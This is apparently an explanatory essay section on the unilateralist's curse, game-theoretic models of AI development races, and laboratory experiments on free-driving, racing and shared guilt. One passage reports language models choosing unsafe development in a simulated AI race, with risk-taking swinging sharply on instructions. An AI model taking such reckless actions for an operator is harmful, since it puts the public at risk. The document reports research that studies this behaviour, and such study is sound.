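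These figures hold only if the nations' errors are independent and the nations want the same thing. If all twenty relied on the same climate model, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance of a mistaken launch would be closer to the 15.9 per cent for a single nation. If they agreed on the facts but wanted different amounts of cooling, the nation that wanted the most would set the level for everyone, which is known as the free-driver problem.

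### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which anyone acting for the common good in such a situation should become less likely to act alone, by enough that the bias would disappear if everyone did the same. They describe three ways to comply.

The simplest is to share data and reasoning before anyone decides, provided the agents know who the others are.

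An agent can also correct its own estimate without talking to anyone. Its decision matters only if nobody else would go ahead, so it should ask what the project would be worth in that case. If four equally competent people have examined the project and rejected it, a mildly favourable estimate is probably a mistake. A sensible bidder at an auction bids less than the object seems to be worth for the same reason. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, propose that agents act only on estimates above a threshold T, chosen to maximise the average of V × (1 − F(T − V)^N) over all the values V that projects might have, where N is the number of agents and F is the cumulative distribution of their errors. If the values are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1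 for four. Bostrom and his co-authors doubt that people can often make such calculations, since real projects seldom have a value that fits on a single scale.

The remaining option is for agents to keep their own opinions but defer to the group when they act ("comply in action, defy in thought"). They might obey existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or act on the result they would expect from one. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, although the outcome would depend on that person's judgement and few people would accept the rule.

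Holding a vote requires deciding who should take part. If only those able to carry out the project vote, the result may favour it, because some of the people who thought it a bad idea will never have developed the ability. The outcome may also affect millions of people who had no vote.

### What one exception costs

The table extends the model to a case where all five agents adopt a cautious rule and a case where four adopt it while the fifth still acts on any estimate above zero. The project is again harmful (V = −1). In the right-hand column, the four apply the rule among themselves, so a majority means at least three votes.

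| Rule | Chance of the project if all five follow it | Chance if one does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act on any estimate above 0 | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Act only on an estimate above 1 | 10.9% | 23.3% |
| One chosen agent decides | 15.9% | 29.2% |
| Hold a majority vote | 3.1% | 17.0% |
| Average the estimates and act if the result is above 0 | 1.3% | 17.8% |

Bostrom and colleagues compare the payoffs of such rules only when everyone follows them. Most of the benefit remains if one agent in five does not. If the other four raise their threshold to 1, the chance of the harmful project still falls from 57.8 to 23.3 per cent. But no rule that those four adopt can bring it below 15.9 per cent, the chance that the fifth agent mistakenly goes ahead on its own.

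If the fifth agent is determined, it goes ahead whatever it estimates, so the chance that someone goes ahead is 100 per cent under every rule. Partial restraint therefore helps against honest error but, in this model, does nothing against a determined agent. The model does not include time, however, so it leaves out any benefit from delay.

Caution can stop a good project from going ahead, but the chance of this can be small. If V is +1 and all five agents wait for an estimate above 1, at least one still goes ahead 96.9 per cent of the time.

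### When one party can block a treaty

The curse also applies when any one party can block an action. In Norse myth, the goddess Hel agrees to release the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to a treaty that every signatory must ratify and to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If a treaty is worth +1 to the world and each of five states can block it, the chance that at least one wrongly does so is again 57.8 per cent.

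Without a treaty, the state most optimistic about a technology decides whether anyone builds it. If a treaty needs unanimous consent, the state most pessimistic about the treaty can block it. These may well be the same state, in which case the unanimity rule gives the state most likely to build the technology a veto over the rules meant to restrain it.

### Objections to conformity

Bostrom and colleagues admit that the historical record may not support their principle. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. In their example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of the officials with access to the documents presumably thought they should stay secret, so it seems Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had followed the principle.

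They reply that people may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones, and that a vote including the public might have favoured the leak. They also suggest that a bias towards unilateral action did some good in past societies by offsetting excessive deference. This last reply leaves the mathematics intact but makes the advice harder to follow, because an agent would have to judge whether its own society is too conformist before deciding how far to conform.

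*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the concession more weight. It lists people whose defiance did great good, among them Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led slaves to freedom. It argues that social pressure, punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already discourage people from acting alone, so a general principle of conformity would add another obstacle to progress. It recommends arguing about a project's specific harms instead.

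Several of these examples do not fit the model. The agents in the model all want the same thing, but Schindler did not share the aims of the authorities he deceived. The essay also accepts that some fields, such as weapons technology, call for particular caution, though it argues that well-meaning people acting alone are a minor part of the danger there. Its case is strongest for actions whose failures are small or reversible, whereas the precautionary principle mainly concerns actions whose failures are large and irreversible.

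Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but doubts that it matters everywhere. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Markets also depend on entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people consider worthless. He thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, because society has not yet built protections there. He places future AI in all three categories. That narrows the principle to cases where extra caution is easier to defend but nobody can impose it.

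### Races in which safety costs speed

A developer in a race gains by finishing first, and may neglect safety to do it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a simple model of this, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

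Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cost is a slightly greater chance of disaster in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. These balance when

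s = μ / (e × n)

with s capped at 1. Safety therefore falls as the teams become more numerous or more hostile. It rises when capability matters more, because corner-cutting then wins less.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when μ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
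|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the risk in the model is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only the precautions that its lead over the second team allows, so a close race is dangerous. Adding competitors usually increases the risk, but it can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal.

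Every team in this model fears disaster, but a small extension shows what happens if one does not. With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, and neither team knowing any capability, both would normally choose complete safety. If one team instead takes no precautions and the other keeps all of its own, the reckless team wins 87.5 per cent of the time and causes a disaster whenever it wins. The careful team's best reply is to cut its own safety to two thirds. It then wins more often, but the overall risk of disaster falls only from 87.5 to 85.2 per cent.

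In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, the firms devote a larger share to speed, and disaster becomes more likely if AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that merging firms or regulating their resources can help in some circumstances.

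### When a shared disaster fails to deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first circulated in December 2025, argues that the prospect of a large disaster may not make everyone wait. In the model, two players can deploy AGI, which has a value V. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π. Otherwise it causes a disaster in which each player loses D, whoever deployed. The follower receives a share S of the value.

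Leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

A player prefers to lead when the leader's payoff exceeds the follower's. The term (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs and cancels, so the threshold, V = I / ((1 − 2S)π), does not depend on the size of the disaster.

For example, let I = 1, π = 0.8, D = 10 and S = 0, so the winner takes everything. The players race to deploy once V passes 1.25, but the expected payoff from deployment, including the risk of disaster, is negative until V reaches 3.75. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. At V = 2, the leader expects −1.4 and the follower −2, so leading is better even though both lose. A worse disaster widens the suicide region. If D doubles to 20, the players still race once V passes 1.25, but the expected payoff from deployment is negative until V reaches 6.25.

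Tan also considers players who think they are safer than their rivals. Both players may believe this, although at least one would be wrong. For such players, leading has an added benefit of D multiplied by the difference in safety, which Tan calls the saviour premium, so they deploy sooner the more they fear disaster. In the example, a player that rates its own chance of safe deployment at 80 per cent and its rival's at 75 per cent will deploy at V = 0.625, half the previous threshold.

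The argument depends heavily on the follower's payoff leaving out the possibility that neither player deploys. At V = 2, both would then get 0, which is better than leading or following. Tan excludes this possibility because he is modelling a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. He contrasts it with a nuclear standoff, where holding back can preserve the peace, so the prospect of a worse war does deter attack. His result is better read as a claim about rivals who will deploy anyway than as proof that shared danger never deters.

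Tan proposes changing the payoffs. A regulator could require the leader to post a bond of 2D and forfeit it for deploying without a safety certificate, so that the leader would face the full loss to both players. He concedes that nobody could post a bond worth twice the loss from global ruin, though a smaller one would still help. Sharing the prize also works. In the example, guaranteeing the follower 40 per cent would remove the suicide region. Both remedies need an institution that can collect from the world's most powerful developer.

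### When rivals can slow down together

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result by assuming that developers can see and respond to one another. The September 2026 paper followed proposals by AI company leaders to control the pace of frontier AI development, and analyzes when profit-seeking firms would do so without government intervention.

Two firms each choose a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, full-speed development, and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk unless the frontier is above the threshold, when a disaster can happen at any moment with a hazard rate λ, which may grow as the frontier moves further ahead.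 The risk continues during a pause until the threshold catches up with the frontier. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, where α is greater than β. Both firms discount future profits at rate r. If they are level and both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace, which means moving along the threshold at speed g, their profits grow more slowly, at g(α − β), but there is no danger.

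Take a discount rate of r = 0.15 a year, α − β = 0.10 and g = 0.5, and suppose the hazard is constant above the threshold. For two firms level with each other and with the threshold, the present value of each path, as a multiple of current yearly profit, is

Pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1 / 0.10 = 10

Racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) = 1 / (0.05 + λ)

Joint racing is worth 14.3 at a hazard of 2 per cent a year and 6.7 at 10 per cent. Joint racing and joint pacing are worth the same at 5 per cent, and pacing is worth more at any higher hazard.

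Each firm chooses only its own speed, so this comparison is not the full equilibrium condition. Fudenberg and Koh look for strategies that depend on the current position and that neither firm would want to change. In their pacing strategy, the firm that is behind races to catch up. A leader near the threshold waits for it if it gains by waiting, and once level they move together at the speed of safety. Two cutoffs divide the possible cases. The lower, (1 − g)(α − β), is the 5 per cent already found. The upper, (1 − g)α, depends on α itself, not just the difference α − β, so the table assumes α = 0.30 and β = 0.20.

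| Hazard per year in the example | General condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | λ < (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not |
| From 5% to 15% | Between the cutoffs | Both racing and pacing are equilibria |
| Above 15% | λ > (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and always racing is not |

When the hazard is low, either firm can gain by racing forever instead of pacing, whatever its rival does. In the middle range, both would prefer to pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race would only lose position by slowing down. Each should therefore do what it expects the other to do, as in the last row of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table. When the hazard is high, a firm with a lead would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never does, so always racing no longer makes sense.

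If the hazard is not constant, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an effective hazard, the constant rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value. Patient firms are then more inclined to pace, because they care more about the greater dangers later in the race. Faster safety research also makes pacing easier to sustain, which gives differential technological development a second benefit. In the constant-hazard example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs from 5 and 15 per cent to 2 and 6 per cent.

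Firms already far above the threshold may prefer to keep racing. In the example, with a hazard of 10 per cent, two equally advanced firms prefer to pause if safety will catch up within about 3.2 years. If the wait is longer, they do better by racing on, because during a pause they would still bear the risk and would also give up growth. An agreement to pause that was worthwhile early on can therefore stop being worthwhile.

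Firms can also hide their capabilities. In an extension of the model, a new capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when a firm deploys it, after a lag of L. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds up a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is low, can survive any lag if the hazard is high, and in between survives only if the lag is short enough. With the example's figures, the longest lag pacing can survive is about one year at a hazard of 6 per cent, two years at 7 per cent and nearly six years at 10 per cent. Secrecy does most harm when the case for pacing is only just strong enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to internal models could shorten the lag.

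### A rival who may never stop

An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models something closer to a determined developer. Firms can stop advancing the technology but cannot restart. The danger comes from these advances, so it ends when both firms stop. If the firms are rational and each immediately sees when the other stops, competition pushes the technology only to a definite limit. A firm at that limit knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too.

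In the next version of the model, the rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops, and news of a stop arrives after a delay. In an illustrative example with an average delay of two periods, a firm that puts the chance of a rational rival below about 9 per cent will race in every equilibrium. Between about 9 and 17 per cent, racing forever and stopping immediately are both equilibria. Above that, two rational firms become less likely to race forever as trust grows. These percentages are low because disaster in the example is likely within a period or two of racing, so even a slim chance that both firms will stop makes stopping worth the risk.

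Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can help or hurt cooperation. It makes stopping first safer, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But a firm also loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. At some levels of trust, cooperation first breaks down as monitoring improves, then returns once news travels fast enough.

This analysis assumes two rational firms that fear each other. If the rival really is a type that never stops, the frontier keeps advancing and disaster is certain to happen eventually, whatever the rational firm does.

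### Who knows the danger and who suffers from it

Players share the disaster equally in both Tan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, but the shared danger deters them only in the latter. Tan's player expects its rival to deploy anyway, so holding back would not reduce the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival can respond to a slowdown by slowing down too, so the danger gives players a reason to cooperate. If the rival is determined to build regardless, the other firm faces the same situation as Tan's player.

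The assumption that the firms would share in the disaster is a strong one. In the worked example, a firm that expected the harm to fall entirely on other people would value racing at 1 / 0.05, or 20, and pacing at 10, so it would race however high the hazard was. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, and note that firms that also cared about the wider damage would find pacing easier.

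The firms in their model also know the hazard and the safety threshold. Real developers disagree about both, so the unilateralist's curse applies again. Suppose the true hazard is 7 per cent, and each firm's estimate of it has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A firm that puts the hazard below the 5 per cent cutoff will think racing better than pacing. The chance of a single firm making that mistake is 15.9 per cent, but the chance that at least one firm does is 29.2 per cent with two firms and 57.8 per cent with five. This is only a rough combination of the two models, since firms might learn from each other's behaviour. Still, even if every firm agrees that a disaster would be terrible for everyone, a firm that thinks it unlikely may race.

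The models also reach different conclusions about transparency because they reveal different information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable each of them is, so the leader knows how little safety it can maintain while staying ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, a developer learns whether its rival is keeping to the agreed pace and can respond before falling far behind. An inspector who could confirm a firm's speed without publishing its exact capabilities might provide most of the benefit with less of the danger, although speed and capabilities are hard to separate in practice.

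A developer with a lead can delay danger by slowing down, even if its rival won't. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader at the safety threshold can move at speed g while the rival races to catch up, and nobody is in danger until the rival does. If g is half of full speed, a lead worth six months of full-speed development gives a year of safety. A developer that is level or behind gains no time by slowing down, because its rival is the one advancing the frontier.

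The value of a delay depends on who else has to wait. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a laboratory that keeps a finished AI model to itself. In the baseline figures, well-resourced adversaries find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average, for instance through theft or from a competitor, while ordinary defenders take about 1.43 years. Withholding the model therefore delays defenders longer than it delays these adversaries. It may still be the better choice, because it also keeps the model from casual misusers, who have few other ways to get one.

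## Laboratory experiments on unilateral action and racing

Mathematical models show what people would do if they understood their incentives and followed them. To see how people really behave, economists pay volunteers to play games with the same incentives. Some games simulate a country cooling the planet on its own, others a race between two companies, and others a choice that people can excuse by saying someone else would make it anyway.

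### The free driver

The twentieth nation in the aerosol example might simply want a cooler planet than the others do. Reflecting sunlight is cheap enough that one country might manage it alone. In 2012 the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman called such a country a free driver, a play on "free rider", which means someone who leaves others to pay for something everyone wants, such as lower carbon emissions. A free driver covers the cost of the action and imposes more of it than the others want.

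Weitzman set out a formal model in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015). As a small example, suppose three countries want 2, 6 and 10 units of cooling. Each loses 10 for every unit the actual amount is above or below what it wants. A country pays 4 for each unit it produces.

| Total cooling | Loss to country wanting 2 | Loss to country wanting 6 | Loss to country wanting 10 | Cost of production | Total |
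|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 60 | 100 | 0 | 180 |
| 2 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 8 | 128 |
| 6 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 24 | 104 |
| 10 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 160 |

The third country gains 10 from each unit and pays only 4 until the total reaches its ideal of 10, so it keeps producing up to that point. The other two produce nothing because the planet is already colder than they would like. The best total for the three countries together is 6. Sharing information would not help, because nobody has made a mistake.

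Weitzman's remedy is to require a supermajority vote for more cooling. The size of the supermajority depends on how the harm from too much cooling compares with the harm from too little. If a country loses *a* from one unit too much and *b* from one unit too little, the required share of votes is *a* / (*a* + *b*). At that share, the gains to countries that want another unit equal the losses to those that don't.

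In the example, a unit too much cooling does as much harm as a unit too little, so the threshold is half the votes. Two of the three countries vote to go from 5 units to 6, but only one votes to go on to 7, so the cooling stops at 6, the best level. If a unit too much did three times as much damage as a unit too little, the threshold would be three quarters. All three countries would then have to agree, and the cooling would stop at 2. The rule is precautionary in that more countries have to agree when overshooting is more harmful, but the third country can still ignore the result.

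### Testing the free-driver model

Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested the model with 144 students at the University of Bologna. The students worked in teams of two, and each team played a country. Each team had an ideal cooling level of 2, 6 or 10 units and received 150 tokens a round, with the same losses and costs as in the example. The instructions called the cooling "production" and never mentioned the climate. Teams played ten rounds against one other team, then fifteen in groups of six that contained two teams with each ideal. Students earned an average of about 20 euros for a two-hour session.

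In the groups of six, theory predicted 10 units of cooling, and the average was 9.8. The two teams that wanted the most cooling produced 86 per cent of it. Total earnings were 82 per cent of the maximum. The teams wanting the most cooling earned 115 tokens a round, compared with 70 for those wanting the least.

In half of the sessions, teams could also undo one another's cooling, as a country might by spraying particles that absorb sunlight. Theory predicts that the teams wanting 10 units will then produce as much as the rules allow, the teams wanting 2 will cancel it out, and the teams in the middle will supply the last 6. The planet would end up at the best temperature, but the wasted effort would reduce earnings to 67 per cent of the maximum.

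They actually fell to 34 per cent. Average cooling was 5.97 units, almost exactly the best level of 6, but groups hit 6 in only 4.4 per cent of rounds. Total cooling was zero or below in about 23 per cent of rounds and 15 or more in about 16 per cent. Abatayo and colleagues suggest that teams stopped short of the extremes because they hoped to avoid escalation, which made each team's next move hard to predict. The resulting swings cost the groups about twice as much as the tug of war itself. The swings shrank as teams gained experience but never disappeared, and they were much smaller when only two teams played.

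Even the teams that most needed a defence, those wanting 2 units, earned less with one: 33 tokens a round, compared with 70 without. If the nineteen nations could reverse the twentieth's project, they might harm themselves more than the project does. The evidence comes from only six groups in each version of the game, and the teams could not talk to one another. Abatayo and colleagues think communication would probably improve the results.

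The other countries could also pay the free driver to cool less. In the three-country example, going from 10 units to 6 would save the first two countries 40 each. The third would lose 40 by missing its ideal but save 16 in production, for a net loss of 24. Any total payment between 24 and 80 could therefore leave all three better off. But each of the first two would rather the other paid, and the third might take the money and not cut back. The Bologna researchers also ran versions with transfers and with a treaty. *Governing Climate Geoengineering: Side Payments Are Not Enough* (2023), led by Riccardo Ghidoni, is their follow-up paper on transfers.

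### Less extreme than predicted

Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2024), in *Solar Geoengineering, Free-Driving and Conflict*, repeated the game with 192 students at the University of Wyoming. The students played as individuals in groups of three, and the researchers reshuffled the groups after each of the twenty rounds so that nobody could build a reputation.

Average cooling was 10.01 units, again almost exactly what theory predicts. But the free drivers produced only 6.40 of these units. Players wanting 6 units produced 2.41, and players wanting 2 produced 1.21, though theory predicts both would produce nothing. Cherry and colleagues therefore describe free driving as less extreme than predicted.

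The free drivers were topping up the total to their own ideal and saving money by producing less themselves, not showing restraint. The other two players produced 3.62 units between them, so a free driver who wanted a total of exactly 10 had to add 6.38, and the average free driver added 6.40. Similarly, a country that deploys less than observers feared may do so because other countries have already supplied part of the total it wants.

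The total fell slightly, to 9.15 units, when some players were richer than others. In another version, only the largest single contribution counted, and it set the level for the whole group. Free drivers could no longer rely on help and produced 9.11 units each. The other players still spent money on an average of about 6 units, which had no effect.

When players could counteract one another, groups whose members had equal endowments produced and cancelled about half as much as theory predicts. Yet players earned only 25 to 50 per cent of the best possible total, compared with a predicted 59 to 68 per cent. As in Bologna, poor coordination reduced earnings more than deliberate conflict did.

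### A race between two companies

Developers who want the same outcome may still take risks to reach it first. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online and asked them to run rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which advanced them by 1 step, or unsafe development, which advanced them by 1.5. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

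Players also earned more in each round from unsafe moves. Two safe players received 1 point each, and two unsafe players received 2 each. If only one played safe, that player received 0.6 and the unsafe player 2.4. However, a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

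The table gives expected earnings under these rules for players who never change their choice, in a race of average length. The right-hand column shows how often the 338 players in the main analysis chose unsafe development from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against a safe rival | Always safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
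|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 56.4% |

At the two higher risk levels, both players do much better if both stay safe. But a player needs only a small lead to win. Against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe move in a nine-round race wins the whole prize with a setback risk of 10 per cent, even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent. That move raises expected earnings from 59 points to about 99. Against a rival who always plays unsafe, always playing unsafe is better than staying safe at every level of risk.

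Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to be more careful at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and a player's taste for gambling, measured beforehand, to predict unsafe choices. The results supported neither prediction. The study could easily have missed a small effect of risk, but it found no sign of a large one.

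The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, after seeing how people had played. This group chose unsafe development more often in a simple comparison, but 69 per cent of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusted for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk.

The positive findings come from exploratory analyses, which look for patterns after the fact and are more likely to turn up chance results. In one, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. That fits the incentives, since staying safe against an unsafe rival earns very little. But the researchers had also planned an analysis beforehand that accounted for differences between pairs, and there the estimated effect was less than half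 as large and narrowly missed statistical significance. The exploratory estimate may be larger because some pairs were more reckless from the start.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead, but only after a round in which both had played safe. This difference was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis included each player's first move. Among players who had just made an unsafe move while their rival played safe, those who were behind were estimated to be slightly less likely to choose unsafe development than those who were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that none of these patterns establishes cause, because a player's earlier choices affect both the score and the rival's behaviour.

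The game also leaves out shared danger. A setback harms only the winner, much as a reckless company might go bankrupt, so a rival's risk-taking can hurt a player only by making that player lose. The experiment therefore cannot settle whether a disaster that threatens everyone would make competitors slow down, a point on which Tan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's differ.

### Language models in the same race

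For *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Han and Fernández Domingos, had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen unsafe development 56 per cent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22 and 33 per cent of the time, respectively.

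Each model also played more uniformly than the human players did. The researchers grouped similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns, all of which occurred among people. Three of these accounted for 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games. Some models responded to danger far more sharply than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

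Instructions made an even bigger difference. Pham and colleagues told some models that the executive running their company was very cautious and others that the executive was very willing to take risks. The share of unsafe choices was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the second instruction, depending on the model. In people, measured taste for risk was almost unrelated to how they played. If a company let such a model make decisions for it, the model's caution would depend heavily on what the company had told it.

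The seven models may not have understood the race. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out expected earnings correctly only 17 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5-7B was not one of the seven, so the test does not show whether they understood. Pham and colleagues describe all their findings as exploratory.

### When someone else would do it anyway

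Glover's weapons scientist takes the job because another chemist would otherwise take it. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested a similar excuse on 252 people in Bonn. Some decided alone whether to accept 10 euros and let a healthy mouse die, or refuse the money and save it. Others decided in groups of eight. Each person who agreed received 10 euros, and if even one agreed, all eight of the group's mice died. The mice were real, but participants learned only afterwards that a laboratory had bred the animals for research and would normally have gassed them as surplus.

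Among people deciding alone, 46.0 per cent took the money, compared with 58.6 per cent of those in groups. Every mouse in every group died. Participants who thought they were unlikely to affect the outcome were more willing to take the money, which suggests that having this excuse influenced their choice.

The excuse had much less effect on the number of mice killed than on people's choices. If people in groups had behaved exactly as they did alone, the chance that all eight would refuse would have been 0.54^8, or about 0.7 per cent. Because one willing person was enough, nearly all the mice would have died even if nobody had used the excuse. The same arithmetic underlies the unilateralist's curse, except that these people took the money knowingly instead of misjudging the harm.

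Falk and colleagues found the same pattern when the alternative to taking 10 euros was a donation to a charity for children with cancer. Among people deciding alone, 39.7 per cent chose the money, compared with 58.3 per cent in groups, and no group made its donation. When participants played again, the share choosing the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points in groups but barely changed among people deciding alone.

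In another version, group members decided one after another and could see what earlier members had chosen. While the donation was still intact, about a third of people destroyed it by taking the money. Once someone had destroyed it, about 95 per cent of those who followed took the money too. This suggests that the first release of a technology may matter a great deal, because it removes a reason for others to keep holding back.

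Glover thought people rely too readily on the excuse that their choice makes no difference, but these participants could have relied on it more. About half of those in the mouse groups put the chance that everyone else would refuse above 10 per cent, when it was about 0.2 per cent given how people actually chose. Each person's excuse was sound, but only because so many others were prepared to act. Of the seventeen people in the charity groups who were certain that their choice would make no difference, three still refused the money.

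### Norms and voting rules

A strong social norm might preserve restraint even when people have the excuse that someone else will act if they don't. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, studied people who could turn down a profitable but selfish deal, knowing that a competitor might take it instead. They conclude that their data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the effect of this excuse. A 2017 version of the paper made the stronger claim that people did not use the excuse at all if a norm classed the selfish act as immoral, but did use it if there was no norm.

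The mouse experiment fits the cautious version better. Many people would presumably call it wrong to kill a healthy animal for 10 euros, but the excuse still had an effect. A new technology may have no settled norm, in which case the excuse could have its strongest effect. Declaring a precautionary norm early might help with developers who look for excuses, but it would have less effect on those who see nothing wrong with building the technology.

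A group can also change how many people must agree before it acts. *Moral Transgressions by Groups* (Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser, 2020) reports an experiment with 4,680 people, recruited online and put in groups of three. Each group voted on whether to take $1.50 meant for a children's charity and divide it equally among themselves. When one vote was enough to take the money, 67 per cent of people voted to take it, compared with 73 per cent when two votes were required and 79 per cent when all three were.

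One explanation is that people wanted the money but hoped others would vote to take it. If a single vote was enough, a person could vote against, keep a clear conscience and still receive a share. To remove this temptation, Feess and colleagues looked at people whose vote would decide the outcome. The effect became larger, with 49, 63 and 78 per cent voting to take the money. In a further version, random votes replaced those of the other two members, so there was nobody to share the guilt with, and the figures were 50, 57 and 67 per cent. The researchers conclude that people like to share guilt and dislike opposing what the rest of their group wants.

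A company board that requires unanimity may therefore make each director more willing to approve something doubtful, because responsibility is shared. The rule still protects the public in this experiment, since a single refusal is enough to stop the action. If the votes in the first version were independent, a group would take the money 96 per cent of the time when one vote was enough, 82 per cent when it needed two, and 49 per cent when it needed three.

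### From volunteers to companies and states

The players in the race could earn a bonus of at most £5, including what they made from a separate gambling task. A company may have billions at stake, and a government may believe its survival depends on the outcome. Higher stakes could make decision-makers more careful or make it harder for them to give up a lead. An experiment with such small payments cannot show which effect is stronger.

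The comparisons within an experiment are more useful than the exact percentages. Abatayo and colleagues allowed counteraction in some groups but not in others that were otherwise alike, so they can conclude that it caused the losses. This is good evidence against the idea that countries could safely restrain a free driver by undoing its work. But real countries wouldn't necessarily lose two thirds of the possible benefit, because unlike the students, they could talk to one another, make threats over trade or use force.

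Organisations also decide differently from individuals. The teams in Bologna, which had to reach agreement, came closer to the theoretical prediction than the individuals in Wyoming, where free drivers produced 64 per cent of the cooling instead of the predicted 86. Since the theory assumes self-interest, companies and governments may also act more selfishly than individuals. But a team of two students is very different from a ministry, and the two experiments differed in other ways too.

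The average behavior of participants can also mislead when one developer is enough to build a technology. Researchers recruit whoever is available and assign them roles, whereas the founders of a technology company chose to enter the race and may be more confident or determined than the typical volunteer.

These games also did not test precaution in the full sense, because the players knew every risk and payoff exactly. The cooling experiments had no uncertainty about the physical effects, and players in the race saw the percentages on the screen.

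Every experiment also had an authority the players could not escape. When Feess and colleagues required three votes, two people who wanted the money could not take it on their own because the researchers held it, whereas real developers often hold the technology themselves.

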